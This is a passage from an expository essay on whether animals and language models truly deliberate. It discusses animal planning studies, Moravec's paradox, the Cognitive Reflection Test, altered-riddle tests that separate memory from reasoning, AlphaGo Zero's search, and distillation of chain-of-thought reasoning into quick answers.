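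This is much better evidence than a single attractive object can give. However, only four of nine crows completed the training, and Boeckle and colleagues don't entirely rule out associative learning. Remembering the platform could make a crow think of the stone, as a nail makes someone think of a hammer, without the crow imagining what will happen in ten minutes. They suggest a test in which the crow sees someone remove or destroy the device before choosing. Either way, these crows remembered something and used it in a new situation, but they didn't have to work through several steps or correct a mistake.

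Two studies of apes come closer to those other parts of deliberation. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where a reward was. The chimpanzees kept their first belief when the evidence against it was weaker than the evidence for it, and changed their minds when it was stronger. The researchers conclude that chimpanzees reflect on the evidence. They may be right, but two competing intuitions of different strengths, as in De Neys's model, could produce the same basic pattern.

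The other study concerns decoupling. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, report that Kanzi could correctly point out where imaginary things were, such as pretend juice someone had poured. In Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, the psychologist Paul Harris warns against comparing this with the abilities of two-year-olds, who routinely invent pretend scenes. The study also involved only one animal, whose education was very unusual.

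It therefore seems likely that some other animals have parts of what deliberation needs, but that long chains of checked reasoning are rare. Monkeys have excellent eyesight and learn movements quickly, yet according to Kabadayi and Osvath they don't solve planning tasks of this kind. This suggests that quick capacities are not enough, at least in the amount that monkeys have. But the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. If ravens and apes both plan, they probably evolved the ability separately, which would mean that it isn't extremely hard to evolve.

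The last step of the argument, from animals to machines, is weaker. Suppose half of all species have the quick capacities, one in a hundred deliberates, and every species that deliberates also has the quick capacities. Learning that a randomly chosen species has them then raises the chance that it deliberates from 1% to 2%, which is still little reason to expect deliberation. A language model differs from a randomly chosen species because its developers are trying to make it reason, whereas evolution has no goal.

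### Moravec's paradox

The argument also assumes that what is rare among animals will be hard for machines. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, suggests otherwise. Computers could already multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people find very hard to do in their heads. People can easily mark every cat in a photograph, but programs didn't match them until the 2010s.

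Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had far longer to improve sight and movement than abstract thought. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which are possible only when the water is calm. People calm it, imperfectly, by concentrating hard. Ripples are easier to make in a shallow pan, just as calculation is easier with an abacus than in one's head. If this is right, people find deliberation difficult because their brains evolved mainly for other things, and a machine need not have the same difficulty.

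Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that the age of a skill only partly explains the paradox. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds that a skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, or there would have been little selection pressure to perfect it. General reasoning is too new for evolution to have refined it much. One sign of this is that the best mathematicians are many times more productive than typical ones, whereas nobody's metabolism is ten times more efficient than anyone else's. Erdil therefore expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, and plumbing and car repair later. The forecast about mathematics has held up well, since AI systems have since proved famous conjectures.

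Constantin had expected nearly the opposite. In the 2017 post, Constantin guessed that deliberation is the hard part of thinking, because perception and movement are what people understand and simulate best. This was a fair description of neural networks at the time, but not of computing as a whole. Constantin's answer to the older programs was that they only followed procedures programmers had written, so saying that they reason would be like saying that a camera sees. That seems right about a calculator, but a network that finds a proof is a much better counterexample to Constantin's guess, because nobody gave it a procedure for that proof.

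### How small an addition could be

The main objection to the argument from rarity is that a rare ability may need only a small addition to common ones. The usual example is the human brain. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reviews neuron counts according to which the human brain is a primate brain scaled up in proportion, and suggests that our superior abilities might simply reflect its total number of neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (2015) puts that number at about 86 billion, compared with an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. The balance between the cerebral cortex and the rest of the brain is also what one would expect of a primate, so *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) calls the human brain "not extraordinary" among primates, apart from its total number of neurons.

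In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Scott Alexander used this kind of argument against the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus held that language models lacked any model of the world and that more data wouldn't give them one. Alexander replied that the roughly five million years between chimpanzees and humans were enough time to enlarge a brain but not to invent a fundamentally new design. On this view, slow thinking emerges when a brain has enough fast thinking, with pattern recognition building on simpler pattern recognition until some upper layers work like formal logic. Alexander was "close to 50-50" on whether this was true.

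Neuron counts can't fully explain deliberation. An elephant has about 251 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as a person, though almost all of them are in the cerebellum. Ravens have much smaller brains than apes but seem to plan about as well. The 2015 article on mutations says that the anatomy and development of the human brain diverged from those of other primates in several important ways. One possible difference is in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that people use in planning. *A Brain for Speech* describes its supposed extra growth as contentious, and says that recent evidence suggests it grew in step with other higher-order areas. It is fair to call the human brain largely an enlarged primate brain, but size isn't the only difference.

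Part of the addition may come from culture rather than the brain. Alexander quotes interviews that the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria held with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one of them that all bears are white where there is always snow and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what color the bears there are. The peasant had seen only black bears and refused to talk about what he hadn't seen. Alexander concludes that people become good at abstract reasoning only if their culture teaches it. But the peasant also said that if a man of 60 or 80 had seen a white bear there and told him about it, one could believe the man. That is reasoning from a supposition, so he may just have been unwilling to take a stranger's premises on trust. On either reading, learning to accept such premises for the sake of argument doesn't require a new kind of brain.

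A defender of the argument from rarity can reply that a small addition to the brain may still be very hard for evolution to find. A safe's combination may be only six digits long, but there are a million to try. Animals had quick perception for hundreds of millions of years before humans appeared, and then abstract thought developed rapidly. This could mean that deliberation comes easily once a brain is big enough, or that evolution had to wait a long time for a lucky change.

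Erdil's comparison of brains and genes strengthens this reply. Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the connections in a brain about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. The genes therefore can't specify the connections, only such things as the brain's general design, its basic instincts and the way it learns. The rest has to come from experience. Training a network corresponds to that experience, and evolution corresponds to the work of the engineers who design the network and its training. If our ancestors became deliberate thinkers through a small change in how their brains learn, more training of an old design might never reproduce that change. Engineers would have to find it themselves. Unlike someone trying combinations on a safe, they can often see that a change has helped a little and build on it.

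### How the description of neural networks has fared

In 2019 Constantin wrote that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not effortful attention or explicit reasoning. That was about right for GPT-2. By 2022 the gap had narrowed. Alexander gave a five-year-old the questions on which Marcus had tested GPT-3, and the child got 73% right against the model's 63%. Alexander then estimated a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. Reasoning models now prove theorems, so Constantin's description no longer fits the field, though it still describes the flaws a reader could find in the text of that time.

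Constantin explicitly rejected the idea that machines would always be like this. In the 2017 post, Constantin argued that in people, effortful attention seems to require awareness, and systematic thought usually involves effortful attention. Because neural networks were not aware, Constantin saw reason to doubt that they would be much good at reasoning, but admitted not knowing whether these links had to hold in principle. Networks have since become good at many tasks that people can do only by systematic thought, and nobody has shown that the networks are aware. The most likely explanation is that the links don't hold for machines.

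Apart from larger networks, chains of thought and the training of reasoning models made the difference. Both changes were fairly small, and neither required abandoning the basic design of the network. Engineers took a few years to find them, which is extremely fast compared with evolution. The engineers also had an enormous quantity of text in which people had already written down their reasoning, which no raven or ape ever had.

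Some researchers still think this design lacks something important. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes bets on networks that model the world, on learning only by trial and reward, and on combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. One of these may well be a better route to reasoning. But the case for them has to rest on what current models get wrong, because the rarity of deliberation among animals would have led us to expect language models to do much less than they already can.

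## What success on quick tasks shows

A language model that solves a tricky puzzle may not have reasoned its way to the answer. Psychologists long inferred, often from the same few puzzles, that people who solved them had reasoned. That inference now looks unsafe even for people, and there are further reasons to doubt it for machines.

The bat and ball puzzle is the standard example. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so

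x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

This gives 2x = 0.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd describes an experiment by Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick which suggests that most people just subtract $1.00 from $1.10, which gives the tempting answer of 10 cents. Even after the experimenters told people that this was wrong, close to half of the online participants gave the same answer again.

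In 2005 Frederick combined the puzzle with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people have to say how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, but many people say 100. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people have to say when it covers half the lake. The answer is day 47, but many people say day 24. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a blog post, cites a review of 118 studies in which 32% of people solved the bat and ball problem, 40% the widget problem and 48% the lily pad problem.

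The test's name reflects the usual view that the wrong answers come to mind automatically and the right ones take reflection. The post's author is a counterexample. Well-trained intuitions about ratios and exponential growth let the author see the answers to the widget and lily pad problems at a glance, but the bat and ball problem takes the author about a minute. The author hates effortful thought and should score zero if the test measured such thought, but scores two out of three.

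### Right from the start

*Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) tested the usual view on 419 people. One problem describes a group of 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and asks whether a member who is strong is more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The description suggests a boxer, but "engineer" is the better answer because engineers far outnumber boxers. Other problems were short arguments like the one about cigarettes, in which the believable answer conflicts with the logical one.

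Participants answered each problem at once, then saw it again and could think for as long as they liked before giving a final answer. The researchers tried to keep deliberation out of the first answer. They gave some people only three seconds, about as long as it takes to read the question and click. Others had to remember a pattern of dots while they answered, which occupies working memory. Some had to do both, and the rest simply received instructions to be quick. On average, the answers to the conflict problems fell out like this:

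| First answer, then final answer | Engineers and boxers | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong, then right | 10% | 6% |
| Wrong both times | 57% | 48% |
| Right, then wrong | 3% | 4% |

When the final answer was right, the first answer had also been right about 75% of the time for questions about groups and 88% of the time for questions about arguments. Most right answers therefore did not come from correcting a tempting first answer. Neither the deadline nor the memory task reduced the number of people who were right both times.

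Each question had only two options, so some of the quick right answers must have been lucky guesses. Bago and De Neys reply that random guessing can't explain why people did much better on control problems, where the tempting answer was also the right one. This shows that people weren't always guessing, but they may have guessed sometimes. On the control arguments, 23% of first answers were wrong. If all of these were unlucky guesses, there should be about as many lucky guesses on the conflict problems, where 46% of first answers were right. Guessing could therefore account for up to half of the quick right answers on arguments. The same calculation gives only about a quarter for the questions about engineers and boxers, so guessing leaves many of the quick right answers unexplained.

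Choosing between two options is easier than producing a number, so Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, ran seven studies on the bat-and-ball problem itself. They again questioned whether sound reasoning requires slow correction. Meyer and Frederick are not convinced that most right answers to the problem are intuitive. Some evidence supports them. *Slower is not always better*, a study of response times, found that people took longer to reach the right answer, 5 cents, than to reach 10 cents. But some people may begin calculating immediately, so a slow right answer needn't have started as a wrong one.

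According to Byrd, the two sides agree that people sometimes get the answer right without reflecting, but disagree about how often and by what process. When Byrd's team had people think aloud, the share of right answers that came without reflection ranged from about 20% to 80%, with the higher figures coming from the bat-and-ball problem. So a right answer to this problem doesn't show deliberation, even in a person.

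### Why an exam can work for people and fail for machines

The Cognitive Reflection Test still helps predict what people will do. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) lists studies in which people with higher scores were more patient about money, paid more attention to base rates, and made fewer errors in probability. In the paper's own experiment, with 1,706 people, hurrying clearly made judgments worse, while instructions to slow down helped little if at all. The judgments of the hurried and slow groups differed about as much as those of people one point apart on the test.

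Psychologists disagree about why the scores predict so much. Frederick proposed the test as a measure of people's tendency to override their first answer. Others think it measures a generally reflective style of thinking, or just mathematical ability. Lawson and colleagues point out that a factor such as education could make people both more reflective and more familiar with the rules a problem requires. An employer who only wants to predict how well applicants will do can ignore this dispute, as long as the applicants resemble the people in the studies.

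Exam scores indicate people's wider abilities because of how people learn. Someone who can solve hard problems in mechanics has nearly always learned arithmetic first, practiced for years, and lived in the same everyday world as the examiner. A language model learns from an enormous body of text, which may include the exam, its answers, and discussions of common mistakes. It may therefore achieve a score without the other abilities that usually go with that score in people.

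Test scores could still predict what models can do, but researchers would have to establish this by studying models. They might well find that models with better scores on one test also do better on many others. But that correlation could disappear once a developer trained a model on that first test.

Some early research drew conclusions about models from a correlation found in people. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, noted that people who avoid the tempting answers tend to be more rational and to have other cognitive abilities. They took the newer models' success as a sign that the models' abilities had also increased remarkably. Those abilities may have increased, but the correlation in people doesn't show that they did.

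The psychologist Michal Kosinski, who worked on a later version of the study, has a reasonable objection to this kind of skepticism. In Reese (2023), *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, he asks why we say that a person who does something must understand it, but look for some other explanation when a model does the same thing. We treat the two cases differently because we already know a great deal about how people's abilities go together. If we knew as much about models, we could infer understanding from their performance too.

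### Reflection problems for language models

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) is a good record of how quickly models' scores changed. The researchers used 150 new problems modeled on the three in the Cognitive Reflection Test, because the originals were probably in the models' training data. They gave the problems to a series of OpenAI models and to 455 people. In one problem, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera.

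| | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 5% | 80% |
| The same, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| The same, told not to explain | 88% | 10% |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer, because they mostly failed to interpret the question. One replied "a lot" when asked for a number of days. The tempting errors became common only in larger models, and GPT-3 made them even more often than people did.

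When told to use algebra, GPT-3 wrote out its steps every time. This did more to prevent the tempting answer than to produce the right one, since the share of other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out steps without being told to. When the researchers told the GPT-4 version to give only the shortest possible answer, it still got 88% right, far more than people did. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the model had well-developed intuitions for these problems, much as the blogger had for the lily pad problem.

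Another of their experiments suggests how a model could acquire such an intuition. They gave GPT-3 examples with solutions before each problem. After two examples, its score on the widget problems rose from 2% to 92%. After seven, its score on the lily pad problems rose from 12% to 92%. Its score on the bat and ball problems rose more slowly, from 0% to about 78% after 30 examples.

Each kind of problem has a shortcut. The answer to the widget problem is the length of time given in the question, and the answer to the lily pad problem is the total number of days minus one. For the bat and ball, subtracting the difference in price from the total and halving the result gives the price of the ball. A model that had learned these shortcuts could solve every new version without working out why they are correct. The models could therefore have used remembered shortcuts even though the problems were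 new and they couldn't have remembered the answers.

The earlier version of the study contains an even clearer case. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the phrase "more than" from the bat and ball problems, GPT-3 got 100% of them right. Without this phrase, simple subtraction gives the correct answer. So GPT-3 was probably doing the same subtraction in both versions of the problems, and the wording determined whether it scored close to zero or 100%.

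### Puzzles with the trick removed

Recent studies test for memory more strictly by altering a familiar puzzle so that the answer a model is likely to remember becomes wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night, and rides out on Sunday, and the solver must explain how. The traditional answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the correct answer is simply that Monday comes after Sunday.

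The researchers gave both versions of every riddle to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each, and gave a few riddles to each of 100 people. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People showed the opposite pattern, with 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Averaged over both kinds, the models scored about 68% and the people about 66%, so the averages alone would not have shown this difference.

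In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. They did respond to the change, using a trick in 83% of their answers to genuine riddles and 50% of their answers to altered ones. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though they differed a good deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped the least, and it usually switched to a plain answer when it should have.

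Fascendini and colleagues also tested the models' memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and those that remembered more riddles also solved more of them. But the better a model remembered a riddle, the worse it did on the altered version. If memory were just a side effect of being a better model, better memory should have gone with higher scores on both versions.

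The comparison with people is less fair on the genuine riddles, because the researchers excluded trials in which a person already knew the riddle but did nothing similar for the models. People mostly weren't misled by the wording "How is this possible?", which the models saw too, even though one could argue that it invites readers to look for a trick and that looking for one is sensible when nearly every question of that form has one.

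All nine models answered with their extended reasoning mode turned off, and the prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. The study is therefore a good test of how well the models answer quickly, but it didn't measure how they would have done with extended reasoning turned on.

Writing out steps doesn't always help. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses mathematics problems so that they ask for a different quantity, and models sometimes give the original answer anyway. In one example, the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model correctly worked out that 100 − 101 = −1. It then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and that 100 − |−1| = 20. The correct result is 99, so the 20 most likely came from the original problem. Such errors were more common with older collections, including variants of GSM8K, than with newer ones, such as problems from a 2025 mathematics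 competition. This fits the idea that models remember older problems better because those have had more time to get into training data.

In November 2026, *TuringSpace* reported a similar result for open models that write especially long chains of thought, tested on visual puzzles of the kind websites use to tell people from programs. When a model started from a wrong belief about a puzzle, it questioned that belief at least once in 89% of attempts, but had given it up by the end in only 7.5%. The models often assumed that a puzzle worked the way such puzzles usually do, even though nothing on the screen supported this. These were not altered versions of famous puzzles, so the result is only indirect evidence about memory, but it suggests that expecting a familiar kind of puzzle can mislead a model even when it has plenty of time to think.

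So the weakness persisted in 2026, at least in quick answers, but it was no longer nearly universal. The models solved about half of the altered riddles, and the best models solved most of them.

### From a right answer to reasoning

The argument from quick success to reasoning can now be set out in four steps:

1. The model gives right answers to a certain kind of problem.
2. The best explanation is that it reasons deliberately about them.
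3. So it reasons deliberately about problems of this kind.
4. So it can reason deliberately about other kinds too.

The premise is usually true, but it depends on how we define the kind of problem. For example, a model that is excellent at riddles can do poorly on questions that merely look like riddles.

Exams make the last step tempting. That step relies on different abilities occurring together, as they tend to in people, but we can't assume that they do in a model.

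Most of the dispute is about the second step. Memory is the main rival explanation, and the extreme case would be a stored table of answers like Block's. How far a right answer favors reasoning over memory depends on how likely each would be to produce it:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(right, if it reasons) / P(right, if it remembers)

Suppose we initially think a model is equally likely to be answering riddles by reasoning or from memory. If it would solve a famous riddle 90% of the time by reasoning and 85% of the time from memory, a right answer raises the probability that it is reasoning only from 50% to about 51%. If the figures for an altered riddle are 90% and 10%, a right answer raises that probability from 50% to 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a right answer to an altered riddle can be much stronger evidence of reasoning than a right answer to a familiar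 one.

A wrong answer to an altered puzzle is good evidence that the model's memory of the original interfered on that occasion. It is much weaker evidence that the model can't reason, since the students who answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem could subtract.

Researchers can rule out remembered answers by using problems written after the model's training ended, but the model may still solve a new problem with a memorized method. To rule that out too, they need to alter problems so that the memorized method fails, and use enough different alterations that the model can't have learned a method for each. They should also include some unaltered riddles, because a model that had learned to give the plain answer to every riddle would do very well on the altered ones alone. Asking a model to complete the text of a problem can show that it has memorized the problem, but a model that fails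 may still remember the answer. The most conclusive test would be to train a model on text that researchers had thoroughly searched for the problems and anything like them, which is expensive and hard to do well.

An AI system that proves a conjecture nobody had proved before also cannot have remembered the proof, but finding such a proof is not a quick task.

A model could pass all of these tests on quick tasks without deliberating, by using a trained intuition that works on new cases, like the blogger's intuition for exponential growth. Buckner could count that as rational inference. To show deliberate reasoning as well, researchers would need evidence that the model works out intermediate results and uses them.

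## How practice turns deliberate work into quick skill

Trained intuitions often begin as deliberate work. A learner driver has to think about each pedal and mirror, but after enough practice the same person can drive while holding a conversation. Psychologists call this change automatization. Automatization makes reasoning harder to identify from behavior alone, because a practiced driver may make by habit the same turn that a learner has to work out.

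Chess is a classic example. As Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed in the 1940s that grandmasters quickly find the most promising moves, while mediocre players often don't consider the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can immediately recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. In Simon's view, intuition is just recognition, in which something in the situation brings back information from memory that supplies the answer.

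Experts still deliberate about what comes to mind. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kahneman said that when strong moves occur to a chess player, System 2 verifies them. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, found something similar in firefighting commanders. They usually thought of only one plan, though he had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying out that plan, fixed any problem they noticed, and turned to another plan only if they couldn't fix it.

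### When trained intuition can be trusted

Klein, a longtime admirer of expert intuition, and Kahneman, who had long documented its failures, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through practice and good feedback.

Chess meets both conditions, and so does neonatal intensive care, where experienced nurses could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. The stock market fails the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he felt the patient's tongue to check. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease to them and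 made his own predictions come true.

People can't tell by introspection whether their intuition meets these conditions, because a skilled hunch feels the same as an unfounded one. Skill is also narrower than it seems. For example, a fire captain with decades of experience may never have faced a fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding.

The nurses also show that quick skill doesn't have to begin as deliberate work. At first they couldn't say how they recognized an infection. Some of the cues researchers later identified were not yet in the medical literature, so nobody could have taught them to the nurses as rules. The nurses probably learned them from the infants they had seen, much as a child learns to tell dogs from cats.

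### A program that learns from its own search

AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, offers an unusually clear machine version of automatization. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned from nothing but the rules and games against itself. Training repeated four steps:

1. Given a position, a neural network outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win.
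2. A search program looks ahead from that position, 1,600 times per move in the first training run. It favors moves that have turned out well so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. At each new position it reaches, it runs the network again and uses the forecast to update its estimates of the moves that led there.
3. The program plays a move, usually one that the search explored often, and continues like this until the game ends.
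4. Training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its forecast closer to the actual result.

Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, training minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast of z, p is the probability the network gives to a move, and π is the probability the search gives to that move. The sum runs over all moves.

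Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move works and raises this to 60%. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move in such positions towards 60%. The next search starts from a better first guess and can use more of its computation to look further ahead.

Silver and colleagues measured how much of this skill the network had learned. They used Elo ratings, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. When the network played its most probable move without looking ahead, its rating was 3,055. An earlier version of AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144. So the network without search played nearly as well as the older program did with it. But with search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Taken literally, that gap gives the network alone less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of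 beating the full program.

AlphaGo Zero was late to learn ladders, which are long chases that can cross the whole board and are among the first things human players learn. The network may have taken so long because it is much harder to see at a glance where a ladder will end than to follow it one move at a time.

An earlier version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, prompted Kahneman's 2017 remark about AI imitating System 1. Leaf reports in *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI* (2017) that Kahneman called Go "a game of intuition". His remark describes AlphaGo's networks well, but the program also searched through possible continuations, which is closer to what Kahneman attributed to System 2.

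Kahneman was more cautious in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Daniel Kahneman*. Asked whether a future program for evaluating business proposals would work like System 1 or System 2, he answered "in a way, neither". He said it would be as fast as System 1, and that people would write other programs to explain its conclusions in System 2 terms. Such an explanation could be useful, but it wouldn't make the original decision deliberate.

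### Chess without search

AlphaGo Zero still searched when it played. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested how well a network could play chess if it learned from a search program but did no explicit search of its own. The team took 10 million online games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program of the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. The team then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the network rated each legal move and chose the one it rated highest.

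The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so it can't have solved most puzzles by remembering the position.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299, and in most of its losses to them, a single tactical blunder decided the game. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning, because when several moves all seemed almost certain to win, it could switch between plans without completing any of them. The researchers got around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, so the network had a little help from search. It also could not recognize a draw by repetition, because its input showed only the current board.

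Ruoss and colleagues also compared other game-playing networks with and without search. Together with the Go result, their tournament ratings show how much search still added:

| | Network's most probable move | Network rates every legal move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

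The Go and chess ratings are on different scales, but search helped every one of these programs.

Networks that play without search have since improved. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that recognizes fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this design beat theirs at a similar size with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a 15-layer network that plays at grandmaster level with one forward pass per move. The network won all five games against a person rated above 2100.

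Such a network may cope less well with unfamiliar positions. Kahneman and Klein named chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a truly new challenge. Fischer random chess creates new challenges by shuffling the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. The pieces move as usual, so a player who works out the consequences of moves loses mainly the knowledge of openings. When Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on Fischer random chess, its rating fell from 2054 to 1539. The two ratings may not be strictly comparable, and the largest network might have coped better, but a drop of about 500 points suggests that much of the network's skill depended on familiar arrangements of pieces.

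### Compressing a language model's steps

Distillation means training a network to directly give the answers that a slower procedure produced. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried it with Llama-2-70B-chat, a language model from Meta. They ran a slow procedure several times on each question, kept the consistent answers without the steps that led to them, and trained the model to give those answers directly.

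Distillation worked for three slow procedures. In the first, the model restated a question more fully before answering. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, the model got 30% right without this procedure, 44.5% with it, and 98% after distillation. When the model had to track a coin through a series of flips, it got 56.1% right without the procedure, 77.2% with it, and 75.7% after distillation. The second procedure removed misleading opinions and irrelevant details from a question. The third compared two replies on several criteria and combined the scores. After distillation, the model made this comparison in four tokens and agreed with human judges more often than the slow procedure had.

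Compression alone can't explain the 98%, since the slow procedure got fewer than half of the questions right. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on its own quick answers, filtered the same way, and it reached 69.5%. More than half of the improvement may therefore have come from practicing the task and discarding inconsistent answers.

Distilling chain-of-thought reasoning failed on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Only about 57% of the answers used for training were correct, which probably contributed to the failure. The problems may also be harder to distill because each step depends on the result of an earlier one, whereas restating a question only makes a short task clearer.

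Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, got further on GSM8K with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. They trained a copy that saw only the problem to imitate a copy that also saw the chain of thought. After training, the first copy got about 92% of problems right, compared with 94% with the full chain, and used about an eighth as many tokens. But it still wrote out a short solution, and it had already scored 86% before this training.

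They also tested graph coloring, in which the model has to color a network of points so that no two connected points share a color. Here the same method failed when they tried to compress the whole chain, and accuracy fell from 29% to 12%. Ordinary training on the finished answers seemed to work much better, until the researchers tried two sets of graphs that needed six colors rather than the usual three or four:

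| | Familiar graphs | Six colors, first set | Six colors, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, full chain | 92% | 45% | 62% |
| Trained to answer directly | 88.7% | 11.4% | 26.2% |
| Trained to skip 70% of the chain | 94.2% | 52.7% | 72.1% |

The second model's scores on familiar graphs are not enough to show that it had turned the slow procedure into a skill. The new graphs were harder as well as unfamiliar, so some drop was expected, and scores with the full chain fell too. But the score of the model that answered directly fell far more than that of the model that still wrote out part of its work. The model that answered directly also scored zero on GSM8K, which the original model could mostly solve even without a long chain.

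Training may not be needed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that changing one set of a model's internal numbers for each question lets it answer correctly more often than when it writes out its reasoning, with far fewer tokens. However, the researchers calculate the change from reasoning written out for that same question, so the slow work still has to be done first.

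### What happens to the steps

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler task that let them see what compression changed. In one version, a network adds a series of numbers and subtracts 7 whenever the total reaches 7 or more. For 5, 4 and 6, the running totals are 5, 2 and 1. Networks failed to learn this when trained only on the final total, but succeeded when they wrote out every running total. The researchers then removed those running totals from the training data one at a time.

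Many of the resulting networks answered almost perfectly with no written steps when the inputs resembled those in training. But accuracy fell on series with unusual sums, and fell further as the researchers removed more steps. The rule and the length of the series had not changed, so a network that still added one number at a time should have been largely unaffected. Networks with few layers could learn the task, and making them wider helped more than making them deeper. This also suggests the networks had found a shortcut rather than learned to carry out the old steps silently, one layer after another.

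Compressing a skill doesn't have to make it less general. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified network can learn to tell whether certain digits in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones. The network first writes out its progress digit by digit, then learns to answer immediately and correctly for every possible string. By then it adds up all the relevant digits together and checks whether the sum is odd, without computing the intermediate results.

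*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a network can also keep computing the intermediate steps internally after it stops writing them out. Training hides the first half of the written steps, then the first three quarters, and so on, while successive layers of the network learn to compute the results that the hidden text used to supply.

### Whether a skill inherits its source's reasoning

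A compressed skill doesn't count as reasoning just because reasoning produced it. A chess master's years of analysis explain why the master's hunches are reliable, but they don't explain what happens in the master's head when a hunch arrives. Similarly, a baker may once have multiplied 14 by 27 to get the price of a tray, but now remembers it without multiplying.

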